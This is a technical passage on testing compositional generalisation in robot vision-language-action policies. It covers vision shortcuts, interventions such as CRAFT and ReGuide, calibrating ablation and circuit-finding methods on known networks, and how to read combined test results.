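A policy that handled objects perfectly but chose the cube and plate at random would succeed in one of 16 rollouts, or about 6%. After ordinary training, which updates the whole network, two of the three models did worse than that, so they were probably repeating the same wrong choice. Training only a small set of added weights in the vision-language part raised π0.5 to 46.3% on new combinations, which is a fairer baseline for that model, but the other two stayed below 3%.

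The choice of cells makes this a harsh test because the two colour words matched in every demonstration, so nothing showed which word decides the cube and which decides the plate. Each cube also started in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its own colour. A policy that had learned "put the cube on the plate beside it" would succeed in all four demonstrated combinations without having learned to choose a plate by its colour. So the policy may not have learned the separate skills that the tester meant the demonstrations to cover. Mixing the colours in a few demonstrations, or shuffling the starting positions, would remove much of this ambiguity.

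### What the policies do instead

A second test by Yang, Na and colleagues used more varied training. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and its Goal suite has ten tasks that share one scene. Six of them involve moving one of three objects to one of five targets. The bowl, for instance, goes to the cabinet, the plate or the stove. Before running any model, they chose five new object-target pairs, leaving out those that might be physically harder. They tested publicly released models and recorded which task each rollout completed first.

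| Model | Success on the six trained pairs | New pairs: did as instructed | Did a trained task with the same object | Did a trained task with the same target | Did another trained task | Did none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
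| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

When a policy completed the wrong task, that task nearly always shared its object or target with the instruction. The instruction therefore had some influence, but not enough to control both steps. In these failures, π0.5 usually took the right object to a familiar place, while π0 usually took a familiar object to the right place.

Averages over pairs can also mislead. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate 88% of the time but succeeded at most 7.3% of the time on each of the other four pairs, so its average of 19.5% isn't close to its success rate on any pair.

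### When the scene stands in for the instruction

One explanation for these failures is a vision shortcut. If a scene appears in training with only one task, the image is enough to identify the task, so the policy can learn to perform it without using the instruction.

The simplest check is to delete the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on the four standard LIBERO suites in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Average success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, so two of the three policies still succeeded more than half the time without an instruction. On the Goal suite, all three fell to about 10% or less, as one would expect, since its ten tasks share a scene and a policy choosing among them at random would pick the right one a tenth of the time.

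An empty instruction is unfamiliar to the policy, so a better control keeps the scene fixed and replaces the instruction with one for a different task that is possible there. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks and scored both the original task and the new one. π0.5 touched the newly instructed object in 30.8% of rollouts and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the original task in 60.9%, though it had not been instructed to. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects or long sequences, so a vision shortcut can't explain every failure, but a lack of skill at the new tasks would not by itself explain why the policy kept completing the original one.

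Removing the object that the policy had learned to handle in each scene raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40% across three models. Removing any object also reduces clutter, which might itself raise success, so a sham control should remove an object that plays no part in either task.

A tester can run the same control on a single image, which avoids the drift that builds up over a rollout. Yang, Na and colleagues took an image from the middle of a rollout in which π0.5 was reaching for the blue cube, named each of the four cubes in turn, and plotted the predicted movements for 30 random seeds. The four sets of movements largely overlapped after ordinary training, but after CRAFT they separated according to the cube named. If the movements don't change, the policy is taking a shortcut by ignoring that word at that moment. A change doesn't establish composition, because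 the policy might still be switching between whole memorised tasks.

When the instruction has a weak effect, it may be possible to amplify it. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

action = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

Suppose the policy moves 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left when told to fetch something on the right. The instruction shifts the action 4 cm to the right, so with ω = 3 the result is −10 + 3 × 4 = +2, or 2 cm to the right. Amplifying the shift this way raised π0.5 from 13.2% to 21.7% on their benchmark when a separately trained vision-only policy supplied the action without an instruction. In the cube-and-plate grid, it raised the best ordinary π0.5 from 46.3% to 66.5%, but neither of the other models passed 7%. It can only help if the instruction already shifts the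 action in the right direction.

### How CRAFT fills the empty cells

CRAFT applies the fixed-scene control during training. It takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to a combination that nobody demonstrated. There is no recorded action for this pair, but another demonstration shows the skill required at that moment. The network forms a "skill representation" from the image and the changed instruction. CRAFT then combines this representation with the scene from the other demonstration and trains the network to predict the action recorded there.

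Some changed instructions alter what the robot should do now, and others alter only a later step. π0.5 reached 84.2% on new combinations with both kinds, 14.7% with only the first, and 0.4% with only the second. On a real robot arm with the same sixteen combinations, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 after ordinary training.

These gains are large, but CRAFT's policy had trained on instructions for the new combinations, without seeing anyone carry them out. With four cubes and four plates, its changed instructions come from the same 12 combinations that the test uses. Testing the policy on a combination it had never met in any form would require keeping some of the 12 out of the changed instructions too. The researchers also chose each method's best of six checkpoints using the same rollouts that they report. This probably makes all the scores for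 new combinations somewhat high, but it favours every method and can't explain a rise from 8% to 84%.

A longer task shows why the tester should look at individual cells. The robot had to pick up a cube, place it on a plate and press a button, with red and blue versions of each. Each demonstration used only red objects or only blue ones. With CRAFT, GR00T N1.7 averaged 31.9% on the six new combinations. Its successes were concentrated in the two where the plate and button had the same colour and only the cube differed. Perfect scores on those two and zero on the rest would average 33%. So GR00T may have learned to separate picking from the rest of the task, but not placing from pressing.

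### Is the skill missing, or aimed at the wrong object?

A policy may fail on a new combination of skills because it never learned a reusable grasp, or because it grasps well but reaches for the wrong object. Two recent papers tend to support different explanations.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AC-VLA* that VLAs memorise whole trajectories, so grasping an object and taking it to its usual target become one movement. They add that the policy relies too heavily on the wrist camera. Once the robot holds the cream cheese, that camera mostly shows cream cheese, which always went to the bowl in training.

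Their first evidence for the camera problem is weak. Without the wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in less than 3% of rollouts even on familiar tasks, but a policy always trained with that image would probably need it even if it wasn't using the image as a shortcut. Their training experiments, which test two remedies, are more informative. One remedy splits each demonstration into short segments with their own instructions and trains on these alongside the full demonstrations. The other hides the wrist image during the placing phase of training. The table gives success rates on two suites of new combinations.

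| Training for π0.5 | Spatial suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| With short segments | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| With the wrist image hidden while placing | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| With both | 64.2% | 73.3% |

The interaction formula used earlier for pairs of components only partly supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the two problems are complementary. On the Spatial suite it is 64.2 − 51.6 − 47.3 + 35.5 = +0.8 points, so the gains add up, as they should if the remedies address different problems. On the Goal suite it is 73.3 − 67.5 − 67.0 + 46.6 = −14.6 points, so the two remedies seem to fix many of the same failures there.

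Retraining also can't show whether the skill was missing, because training on short segments might create a reusable grasp or might teach the policy when to use a grasp it already had.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, investigated this without changing the policy. They write the chance of completing a stage as

P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success, given that it reaches the right object).

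The first factor measures aim and the second measures skill. To estimate skill, they moved the simulated arm to just short of the instructed object, in a pose taken from the training demonstrations, and let an unmodified π0.5 control it from there. They compared the results with runs from the usual starting position, using the same 50 initial states for each task.

| | Usual start | Start near the object |
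|---|---|---|
| Grasps, familiar tasks | 400 of 400 | 362 of 400 |
| Grasps, recombined tasks | 258 of 400 | 383 of 400 |
| Whole task, familiar tasks | 397 of 400 | 343 of 400 |
| Whole task, recombined tasks | 136 of 400 | 266 of 400 |

Moving the arm hurt performance somewhat on the familiar tasks, which serve as a sham control, so the recombined tasks improved despite the move. If starting near the object measures grasping skill alone, π0.5 could grasp the object about 96% of the time once it got there. From the usual start, it must then have reached the object only about 0.645 / 0.958 = 67% of the time, so most of its grasping failures were failures to reach the object.

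In one task, the robot had to move a soup can into a basket in an unfamiliar scene. The near start corrected its aim at the can, raising the grasping rate from 0% to 100%. It did not correct the robot's aim at the basket, so the robot failed while carrying the can and never completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a method called ReGuide, which tracks where the policy is heading, moves the arm when the policy aims at the wrong object or place, and then hands control back. Over 16 recombined tasks, it raised π0.5's success rate from 39.0% to 94.5%. ReGuide had considerable help, because it read the objects' positions from the simulator and limited the policy's movements after handing back control. With a camera-based detector supplying the positions instead, the success rate was 87.5%. To test how much the policy still contributed, the researchers replaced its actions after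 the first hand-back with a fixed routine that lowered the hand and closed it, and success fell to 38.1%.

So the evidence favours the view that π0.5 can still grasp but aims poorly. This may not hold for other policies or skills. In one task, a moka pot replaced a mug. With ReGuide, π0.5 succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts, while GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 2 each. Those two usually reached the pot but failed to pick it up, which looks much more like a missing skill.

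One of the same 16 tasks shows why the choice of cells matters. The instruction is to put a white bowl on the plate, in a scene where the training task was to put a different bowl there. The movement learned in training also satisfies the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues kept this task as a reference, and it accounts for 47 of the 68 successes that π0 achieved without help. Excluding it lowers π0's score from 8.5% to 2.8%.

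### Mixing instructions and hidden states

If a policy has the skills but doesn't combine them when asked, the tester can try to do the combining. One way is arithmetic on the policy's inputs. The recurrent networks that Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained on 20 tasks in 2019 received a separate input signal for each task. To ask for a response away from a remembered stimulus, one can take the signal for responding away from a visible stimulus, add the signal for responding towards a remembered one, and subtract the signal for responding towards a visible one:

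away, remembered = (away, visible) + (towards, remembered) − (towards, visible).

If this works, the difference between "remembered" and "visible" has the same effect in both kinds of task. This is evidence that the network treats memory as something it can add to a task, though it doesn't show where in the network this happens.

A VLA receives words instead of task signals, so Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, worked with its hidden states. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task and, in each layer, averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. This average, called a text latent, summarizes the network's representation of the task. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 16–28% of rollouts, depending on the suite. Adding the task's text latent to the activations raised this to 81–94%. The latent evidently contains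 most of the information that the instruction normally supplies.

To combine two tasks, Li starts with the latent T₁ of the first and gradually moves to the latent T₂ of the second, subtracting whichever is not wanted. The published formula simplifies to

h → h + (1 − 2α) · (T₁ − T₂),

where *h* is the network's activity and α rises from 0 to 1 during the rollout. At the start this adds the full difference between the tasks, halfway through it adds nothing, and at the end it adds the difference in reverse. For "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet", the first task would be putting the cream cheese in the bowl and the second putting the bowl on the cabinet. On 20 new combinations, success rose from 9% to 83% with no change to the weights.

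This is strong evidence that π0 already had what it needed to make both halves of the movement. However, the experimenter chose the two tasks and their timing, which is the part of the problem that π0 had failed to solve. A natural comparison is to give the policy the first task's ordinary instruction and switch to the second's halfway through. If that worked equally well, the hidden states would add little to the explanation. But it might not. Giving one subtask at a time helped a great deal in the Swap Block experiment, but when Yang, Na and colleagues fine-tuned VLAs on separate skills and then requested the skills one at a time, success on new cube-and-plate pairs was only 13–26%.

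It is also unclear what skill each half represents. Li found that the VLAs tended to move to where an object had been in the demonstrations, even when it was somewhere else. A text latent for "pick up the cream cheese" may therefore mean "go to this spot and close the hand". The new combinations use places that the robot had reached in training, so they would succeed either way. Moving the cream cheese would show whether the policy can find the object or only go to the spot.

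### Recombining adapters in a frozen network

Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026), in *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, built a network to make recombination easier. A recurrent core controls a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Ten adapters, small networks that each alter the core's activity in a different way, are active one at a time, with one used while the hand moves out and another while it returns. The network learned five movements, including a straight reach, circles in both directions and figures of eight, without ever training on half a movement.

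The researchers first made the policy perform each movement with all 25 pairings of five outward and five return adapters. Each movement had its own outward adapter, and using the wrong one greatly increased the error. The return adapters were less specialised, with the straight reach and the clockwise circle sharing one and the other three movements sharing another. These results give some evidence that the policy reuses return adapters, but none that it reuses outward adapters, which could each be storing a single movement.

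They then froze the network and tested it on a new path that paired a straight outward movement with a curved return, and a curved outward movement with a straight return. Over 350 rounds, a search adjusted the mixture of adapters used at each time step. The hand followed the path with an error of 0.005, compared with about 0.04 when the same search mixed the task inputs of an ordinary recurrent network.

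The search may have done more than recombine known movements. The error on the five trained movements was around 0.01, so the new path was at least as accurate as the trained ones. With ten adjustable weights at every time step, a search can shape a movement that no adapter produces, much as a learned mask can assemble a skill from unrelated weights. When the search could use only one adapter or task input at a time, the advantage over the ordinary network shrank from about sevenfold to between 2.2 and 2.5. This smaller advantage is better evidence of reusable parts. Repeating the search with untrained adapters would show how much of the result comes from the search.

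### Does success here show inner parts?

One reason to expect this is that, in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, the constituents of a task could be linearly decoded from the networks that generalised. However, constituents that can be decoded need not be separate parts of the network.

A very simple model shows how large that gap can be. Suppose a model stores one weight for every combination it has seen. For a new combination, it adds up the stored weights, each multiplied by the share of parts that the two combinations have in common. A stored combination with the same cube or the same plate counts half, and one with neither counts for nothing. The output for cube *i* and plate *j* is then

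f(i, j) = ½ · (Rᵢ + Cⱼ),

where Rᵢ is the total weight of the stored combinations with that cube and Cⱼ is the total for that plate. All the model can do is add a value for the row to a value for the column, and it builds both values out of whole combinations.

Suppose the model has to predict how long each task takes. Putting a red cube on a red plate takes 5 seconds, a red cube on a blue plate 7, and a blue cube on a red plate 6. Giving these three combinations weights of −3, 8.5 and 7.5 reproduces their times exactly, and for a blue cube on a blue plate the model predicts ½ · (7.5 + 8.5) = 8 seconds. If the total time is the picking time plus the placing time, this prediction is correct, and the model has generalised to a combination it was not trained on. But it has no separate parts for picking and placing. Deleting the weight for "red cube on blue plate" changes the prediction for every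 combination with a red cube and every combination with a blue plate.

The model fails when the effect of one part depends on the other. If the answer should be +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, the same three cells give +1, −1 and −1, and the model's answer for blue on blue is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 instead of +1. A linear readout would still recover the cube and the plate perfectly from the model's input, because the input lists them. A model can therefore have readable constituents and succeed on a grid without having any separate part to remove. Deep networks can learn other ways of comparing combinations, so they don't necessarily have this limit, but a tester can't assume that a particular network has overcome it. A better grid would include some cells that no sum of the parts' effects can get right, such as an instruction to put each cube on a plate of a different colour.

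The model also shows why the cube-and-plate grid was difficult. With only same-colour combinations stored, its output for a red cube on a blue plate is exactly the average of its outputs for red on red and blue on blue. Four cells can't determine the separate values of four cubes and four plates, which takes at least 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 cells, arranged to link all the rows and columns. Real VLAs mostly perform one trained task instead of averaging two, but their demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way.

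More direct evidence has to come from exchanging the supposed parts inside the network. In π0.5 after CRAFT training, Yang, Na and colleagues replaced the skill representation at one moment with one from another rollout and kept everything else the same. The predicted action changed by only 4% on average when the robot was carrying out the same skill in both rollouts, and far more when the skills differed. CRAFT had trained the network to make such exchanges work, so the result doesn't show that ordinary VLAs contain anything similar, and it covers only single predictions. In full rollouts, exchanging the representation only while the robot picks up a cube should change which cube it takes but not which plate it uses, and exchanging it only during placing should do the reverse.

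## Checking the tests on known systems and combining their results

A tester can find out how often these tests go wrong by first running them on a system whose parts are already known. This calibration measures the rate of false alarms, where the test picks out a part that doesn't do the job, and the rate of misses, where it overlooks a part that does.

Suppose a tester builds a policy with 100 components, 10 of which fetch keys. The ablation test flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, so it misses 20% of the key-fetching components and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. More than half of the components it flags (9 of 17) are therefore false positives. If only 5 of the 100 components fetched keys, the same error rates would make about 70% of the flagged components false positives.

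### A chip with 186 misleading transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles, starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They lesioned each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as disabled if the system never drew the first frame.

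| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors whose lesions each stopped only one game are false alarms if taken as evidence of specialisation in that game. They make up about one in ten of the transistors whose lesion did any harm. Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that they specialise "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use. Presumably a game survived a lesion if it didn't need the damaged operation before its first frame. Two of these transistors could even form a double dissociation, if one stopped only Donkey Kong and the other stopped only Space Invaders.

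The chip has parts with distinct jobs, but none of those jobs is running a particular game. A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different components, but the tester still has to find out what each component does. For example, if every door in the test layouts is to the agent's left and every chest is to its right, a component for turning left will look like a component for opening doors.

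Jonas and Kording suggest controlling which code the processor runs, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. The equivalent for a policy is to score it on narrow subtasks in many layouts, then check the component on a task that wasn't used to find it. For example, a door-opening component should still matter when the doors are moved to the right.

Some of the lesions counted as harmless may have disabled transistors that a game needs, because the test would miss any transistor needed only after the first frame. The transistors' neuron-like activity was also misleading. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none was directly related to brightness.

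The rate of one in ten probably doesn't apply to policies. Trained networks often have backups, while the chip has few, so the share of fatal lesions in particular should differ.

### Networks that contain a known program

A closer match is a network built to run a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers after each letter are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. Two more layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture requires them.

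The tester therefore knows the right answers beforehand. Ablating either working layer should spoil the output, and ablating either idle layer should leave it unchanged. But compiled networks are unusually easy to separate into parts, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own set of perpendicular directions. A test that works on them might therefore fail on a trained network.

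*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic set of 86 transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out a computation. The researchers assigned each step of a program to a part of an ordinary transformer, then trained the transformer while replacing one part's activity at a time with its activity on another input, as in resample ablation. If the part matched a step in the program, the transformer had to give the output that the program would give after the same replacement; otherwise, the output had to stay correct for the current input. Without the second requirement, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

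They then ablated each part of the finished networks. The effect of an ablation is the share of outputs it changes. The median effects in one network, labeled case 4, were as follows.

| Replacement | Parts in the circuit | Parts outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another input | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mean activity | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Zero | 0.93 | 0.75 |

With zero ablation, a typical part outside the circuit seemed almost as important as a part inside it. One likely reason is that training allowed the outside parts to contribute a constant amount to the output. Swapping their activity between inputs or replacing it with its mean preserves this constant, but zeroing removes it, and the rest of the network may rely on it.

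Zero ablation also missed a circuit part in case 20, where setting the part's activity to zero changed no outputs but exchanging it changed every output. In case 8, exchanging the activity of at least one part of the known circuit had no effect, so exchange can miss parts too.

The false-alarm rate for exchanges is low partly because the networks were trained to withstand exactly that operation. The result for mean ablation is fairer evidence because the networks never trained on it. Gupta and colleagues also accept that the zero-ablation results may mean the intended circuits are not entirely the true ones, in which case the reference answer used to check the tests would be slightly wrong.

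Circuits that people have found by hand are a much worse standard for checking a method, because they can leave out parts that matter. The study that described GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence about Mary and John did not examine the first feedforward layer, but Gupta and colleagues found that exchanging that layer's activity changed the output 99.9% of the time. If a method had correctly identified the layer, scoring it against the published circuit would have counted that as a false positive.

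### How well do search methods recover the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their networks to compare five methods of finding circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing connections one at a time and leaving out those whose removal barely changes the output. Two versions of subnetwork probing learn a mask, one over whole parts of the network and the other over the connections between them. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A refined version of this method averages the gradients over several points between two inputs.

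They scored each method by how well it ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC did significantly better than both kinds of mask and than basic attribution patching. It outscored the mask over whole parts in about 74% of comparisons. The refined attribution method was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. In one network, however, all the methods except basic attribution patching beat ACDC.

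This is a warning about learned masks, which can also assemble skills that the network never used. But the comparison may understate how well they work, because a mask search relies on gradients to decide what to keep, and the gradients in these networks were very small. They may have been small because the networks had trained until they satisfied every exchange perfectly. The calibration set may therefore have a weakness that ordinary trained networks don't share.

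*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another way to overrate a method. Testers often keep every outgoing connection of the parts a method selects, although the method may have identified only some of those connections. The extra connections can make a poor circuit work, so an isolation test should keep only the ones the method identified. Many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

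InterpBench networks are small, and each runs a single program. They have no environment to act in, so they can't reveal errors caused by drift during rollouts. A tester could adapt the same training method to the key-and-door room, training a policy to walk north whenever the activity of its fetching part is copied from a layout with the key in the north, whatever the current layout. The tester also needs policies built to be non-compositional, such as one that has memorised routes and one that sweeps the room row by row. These check whether the full set of tests wrongly concludes that a policy is compositional.

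### Two networks that draw the same skull

Calibration can also use pairs of networks that behave alike but differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took such pairs from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network draws each image, computing each pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. Users picked the images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. The paper covers three images, a skull in detail and two others in an appendix.

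They converted the evolved skull network into a layered network that computes exactly the same thing. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, until it drew practically the same skull.

In the evolved network, the left and right sides of the image share most of their computation. A neuron whose activity depends only on the distance from the vertical midline has the same value on both sides, so any feature built from it is symmetrical. Other neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network calculates the two sides by combining irregular patterns, and its activity becomes symmetrical only at the output.

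Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time over a range of values. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas every weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They call the evolved arrangement unified and factored, and the trained one fractured and entangled.

These networks are not policies, because they choose no actions and their outputs never affect their inputs, but the result still matters for testing policies. The memorised routes in the key-and-door room fail in unfamiliar layouts, so behavioural tests eventually detect them. The two skull networks give the same output at practically every pixel, and pixels are their only inputs, so no new input could tell them apart and the difference appears only when the networks themselves are changed.

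One weakness of the comparison is that the published examples show weight changes chosen to present both networks at their best, although the researchers say the examples are representative and have released the full set. A tester might also object that the trained network's features lie along directions that don't match single neurons, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues tried another set of directions for the activations and when they changed the weights along random directions. These checks make the objection less likely to hold, but they don't rule out every possible set of directions.

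The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Evolution changed the wiring, while gradient descent worked with fixed wiring, and human users chose the intermediate stages only for the evolved network. Kumar and colleagues point out that when earlier researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were also bloated. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

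Later experiments make the contrast less absolute. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of an evolved network, randomised the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. The resulting network was partly organised, with many symmetrical features. They also started with densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when they kept the same number of weights, so sparse wiring alone was not enough.

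Do and colleagues measured a network's organisation by changing each weight and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass. A weight passes if changing it only opens the skull's mouth, but it also passes if changing it hardly affects the picture. A high score therefore shows robustness to weight changes but does not establish that the network has separate parts.

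*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human users. Changing weights in the resulting skull network altered the picture smoothly and usually left a recognisable skull, but the weights did not control features such as the mouth or eyes separately. Networks can evidently fall between the two extremes. The evolved examples come from so few images that it is unclear how common either extreme is.

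### One behaviour, many explanations

Calibration assumes that there is a correct answer to recover. For an ordinary trained network, several incompatible answers may pass the same test.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

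Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each one with logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity. Each subnetwork had about 536 valid labellings on average, for a total of over 45,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping their activity between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing an intervention test did not settle which algorithm the network used.

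As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for labelled subnetworks, and from 8 to about 3,700 for algorithm matches. No network had exactly one labelled subnetwork. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because each task then had fewer spare neurons.

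The practical problem is somewhat smaller than the totals imply. Two subnetworks count as different even if one only adds a connection that has no effect, and the search tested only whether each subnetwork was sufficient. Requiring each one to be necessary as well would exclude some, but might still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest subnetwork also left more than one.

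The problem seems to affect larger networks too. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in language models. There are so many possible subsets of connections that some add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference doesn't matter if the highest-scoring answer is well ahead of the next one.

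Whether an explanation is unique can also depend on how much error the tester allows. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looked for the smallest working set of neurons in a network whose wiring came from a map of a nervous system. One neuron in the set could be replaced by another with a task error of only 0.078, although removing it without a replacement raised the error to 0.912 and made it seem indispensable. Only the original set passed with an error limit of 0.05, but at least three sets passed with a limit of 0.10. A tester should therefore fix the limit before the search and report how the result changes with stricter and looser limits.

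A claim about compositionality depends on whether the alternative subnetworks all separate the subtasks. Suppose a tester repeats the search in the key-and-door policy and finds ten different subnetworks for fetching. If all ten fetch keys without opening doors, and removing any one of them leaves the policy able to open doors, the tester can claim that the two skills are separable whichever subnetwork they report. If some divisions separate the skills and others mix them, the tester needs a new situation in which the divisions imply different behaviour.

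### Reading the tests together

The tests measure different things, so averaging them into one score would hide the most useful information, the pattern of passes and failures, which suggests what to check next. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, also reports its measurements separately, because a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour well and still do badly on another measure.

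| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not sufficient alone | The component depends on others, such as those that process the image; or the ablation disturbed the whole network | Restore likely partners one at a time, and repeat the ablation with another replacement value |
| Sufficient alone but not needed | Another component can do the same job; or the mask search created the skill | Remove likely backups too, and run the same search on an untrained network |
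| Sufficient alone but not exchangeable | The interfaces don't match; or the two policies use incompatible solutions | Align the activations without training on the task, then try several partners |
| Exchangeable because it does everything | The component completes the whole task wherever it goes | Score it on the other subtasks, and stop the agent when its phase should end |
| Good on new combinations, but no separable part found | The parts lie in subspaces the tester didn't try; one general procedure handles every case; or the new combinations resemble old ones | Search for subspaces, and choose combinations that no trained behaviour can solve |
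| All tests passed | The component does the subtask and is reusable; or all the tests share a flaw, such as a convenient choice of layouts | Fix the component and the predictions, then test them on new tasks and newly trained policies |

A row applies only if its results are clear. "Not needed" should mean that the tester ran enough rollouts to detect a substantial loss and didn't find one. The tester should also run the built policies through the same tests with the same settings, since a search tuned on one network may have different error rates on another.

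### From raw scores to a conclusion

Suppose a tester uses a learned mask to find component A of a key-and-door policy, which seems to fetch keys. The tester runs 100 rollouts per condition from the same starting states, and scores door-opening separately with the agent already holding the key. The first four results are invented but typical.

| Condition | Fetches the key | Opens the door |
|---|---|---|
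| Intact policy | 96 | 95 |
| Without A | 91 | 95 |
| A alone | 88 | 2 |
| Same mask search on an untrained network | 9 | 1 |

A is nearly sufficient for fetching, and the search could not produce the skill from random weights. With A removed, fetching succeeds in five fewer rollouts. If seven successes became failures and two failures became successes, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the loss could easily be chance. These results fit the second row of the table, "sufficient alone but not needed".

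The tester next looks for a backup for component A. Using the method that Gong and colleagues applied to GPT-2, the tester finds that component B gains the most importance when A is missing. Further rollouts give these scores.

| Condition | Fetches the key | Opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Without B | 93 | 94 |
| Without A and B | 12 | 94 |
| B alone | 85 | 3 |
| Without A and a random component the size of B | 90 | 94 |

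If the two losses added up, the policy would still fetch 88 keys without A and B. It fetches only 12, so the interaction is 96 − 93 − 91 + 12 = −76, as expected from redundant components. The test with the random component shows that removing an arbitrary second part of this size does not cause the collapse. B can fetch keys alone, so it is a working alternative to A and not merely a part that had been holding A back.

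Calibration determines how much confidence to place in a report of a redundant pair. Suppose the tester had run the same procedure on 20 policies built with one fetching component and 20 built with two. The tester wrongly reported a redundant pair in one of the first 20 and correctly reported one in 17 of the second 20. If half of all policies have such a pair, about 94% of positive results are correct. If only one in ten has one, about 65% are correct. Both figures are rough because the tester used so few built policies.

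The tester could then write: "This policy has two components that can each fetch the key in the layouts we tested. The policy still fetches the key in over 90% of rollouts when either one is missing, but in only 12% when both are missing. It needs neither component to open the door. We have not tested whether either component works in another policy, and a different division of the network might pass the same tests."
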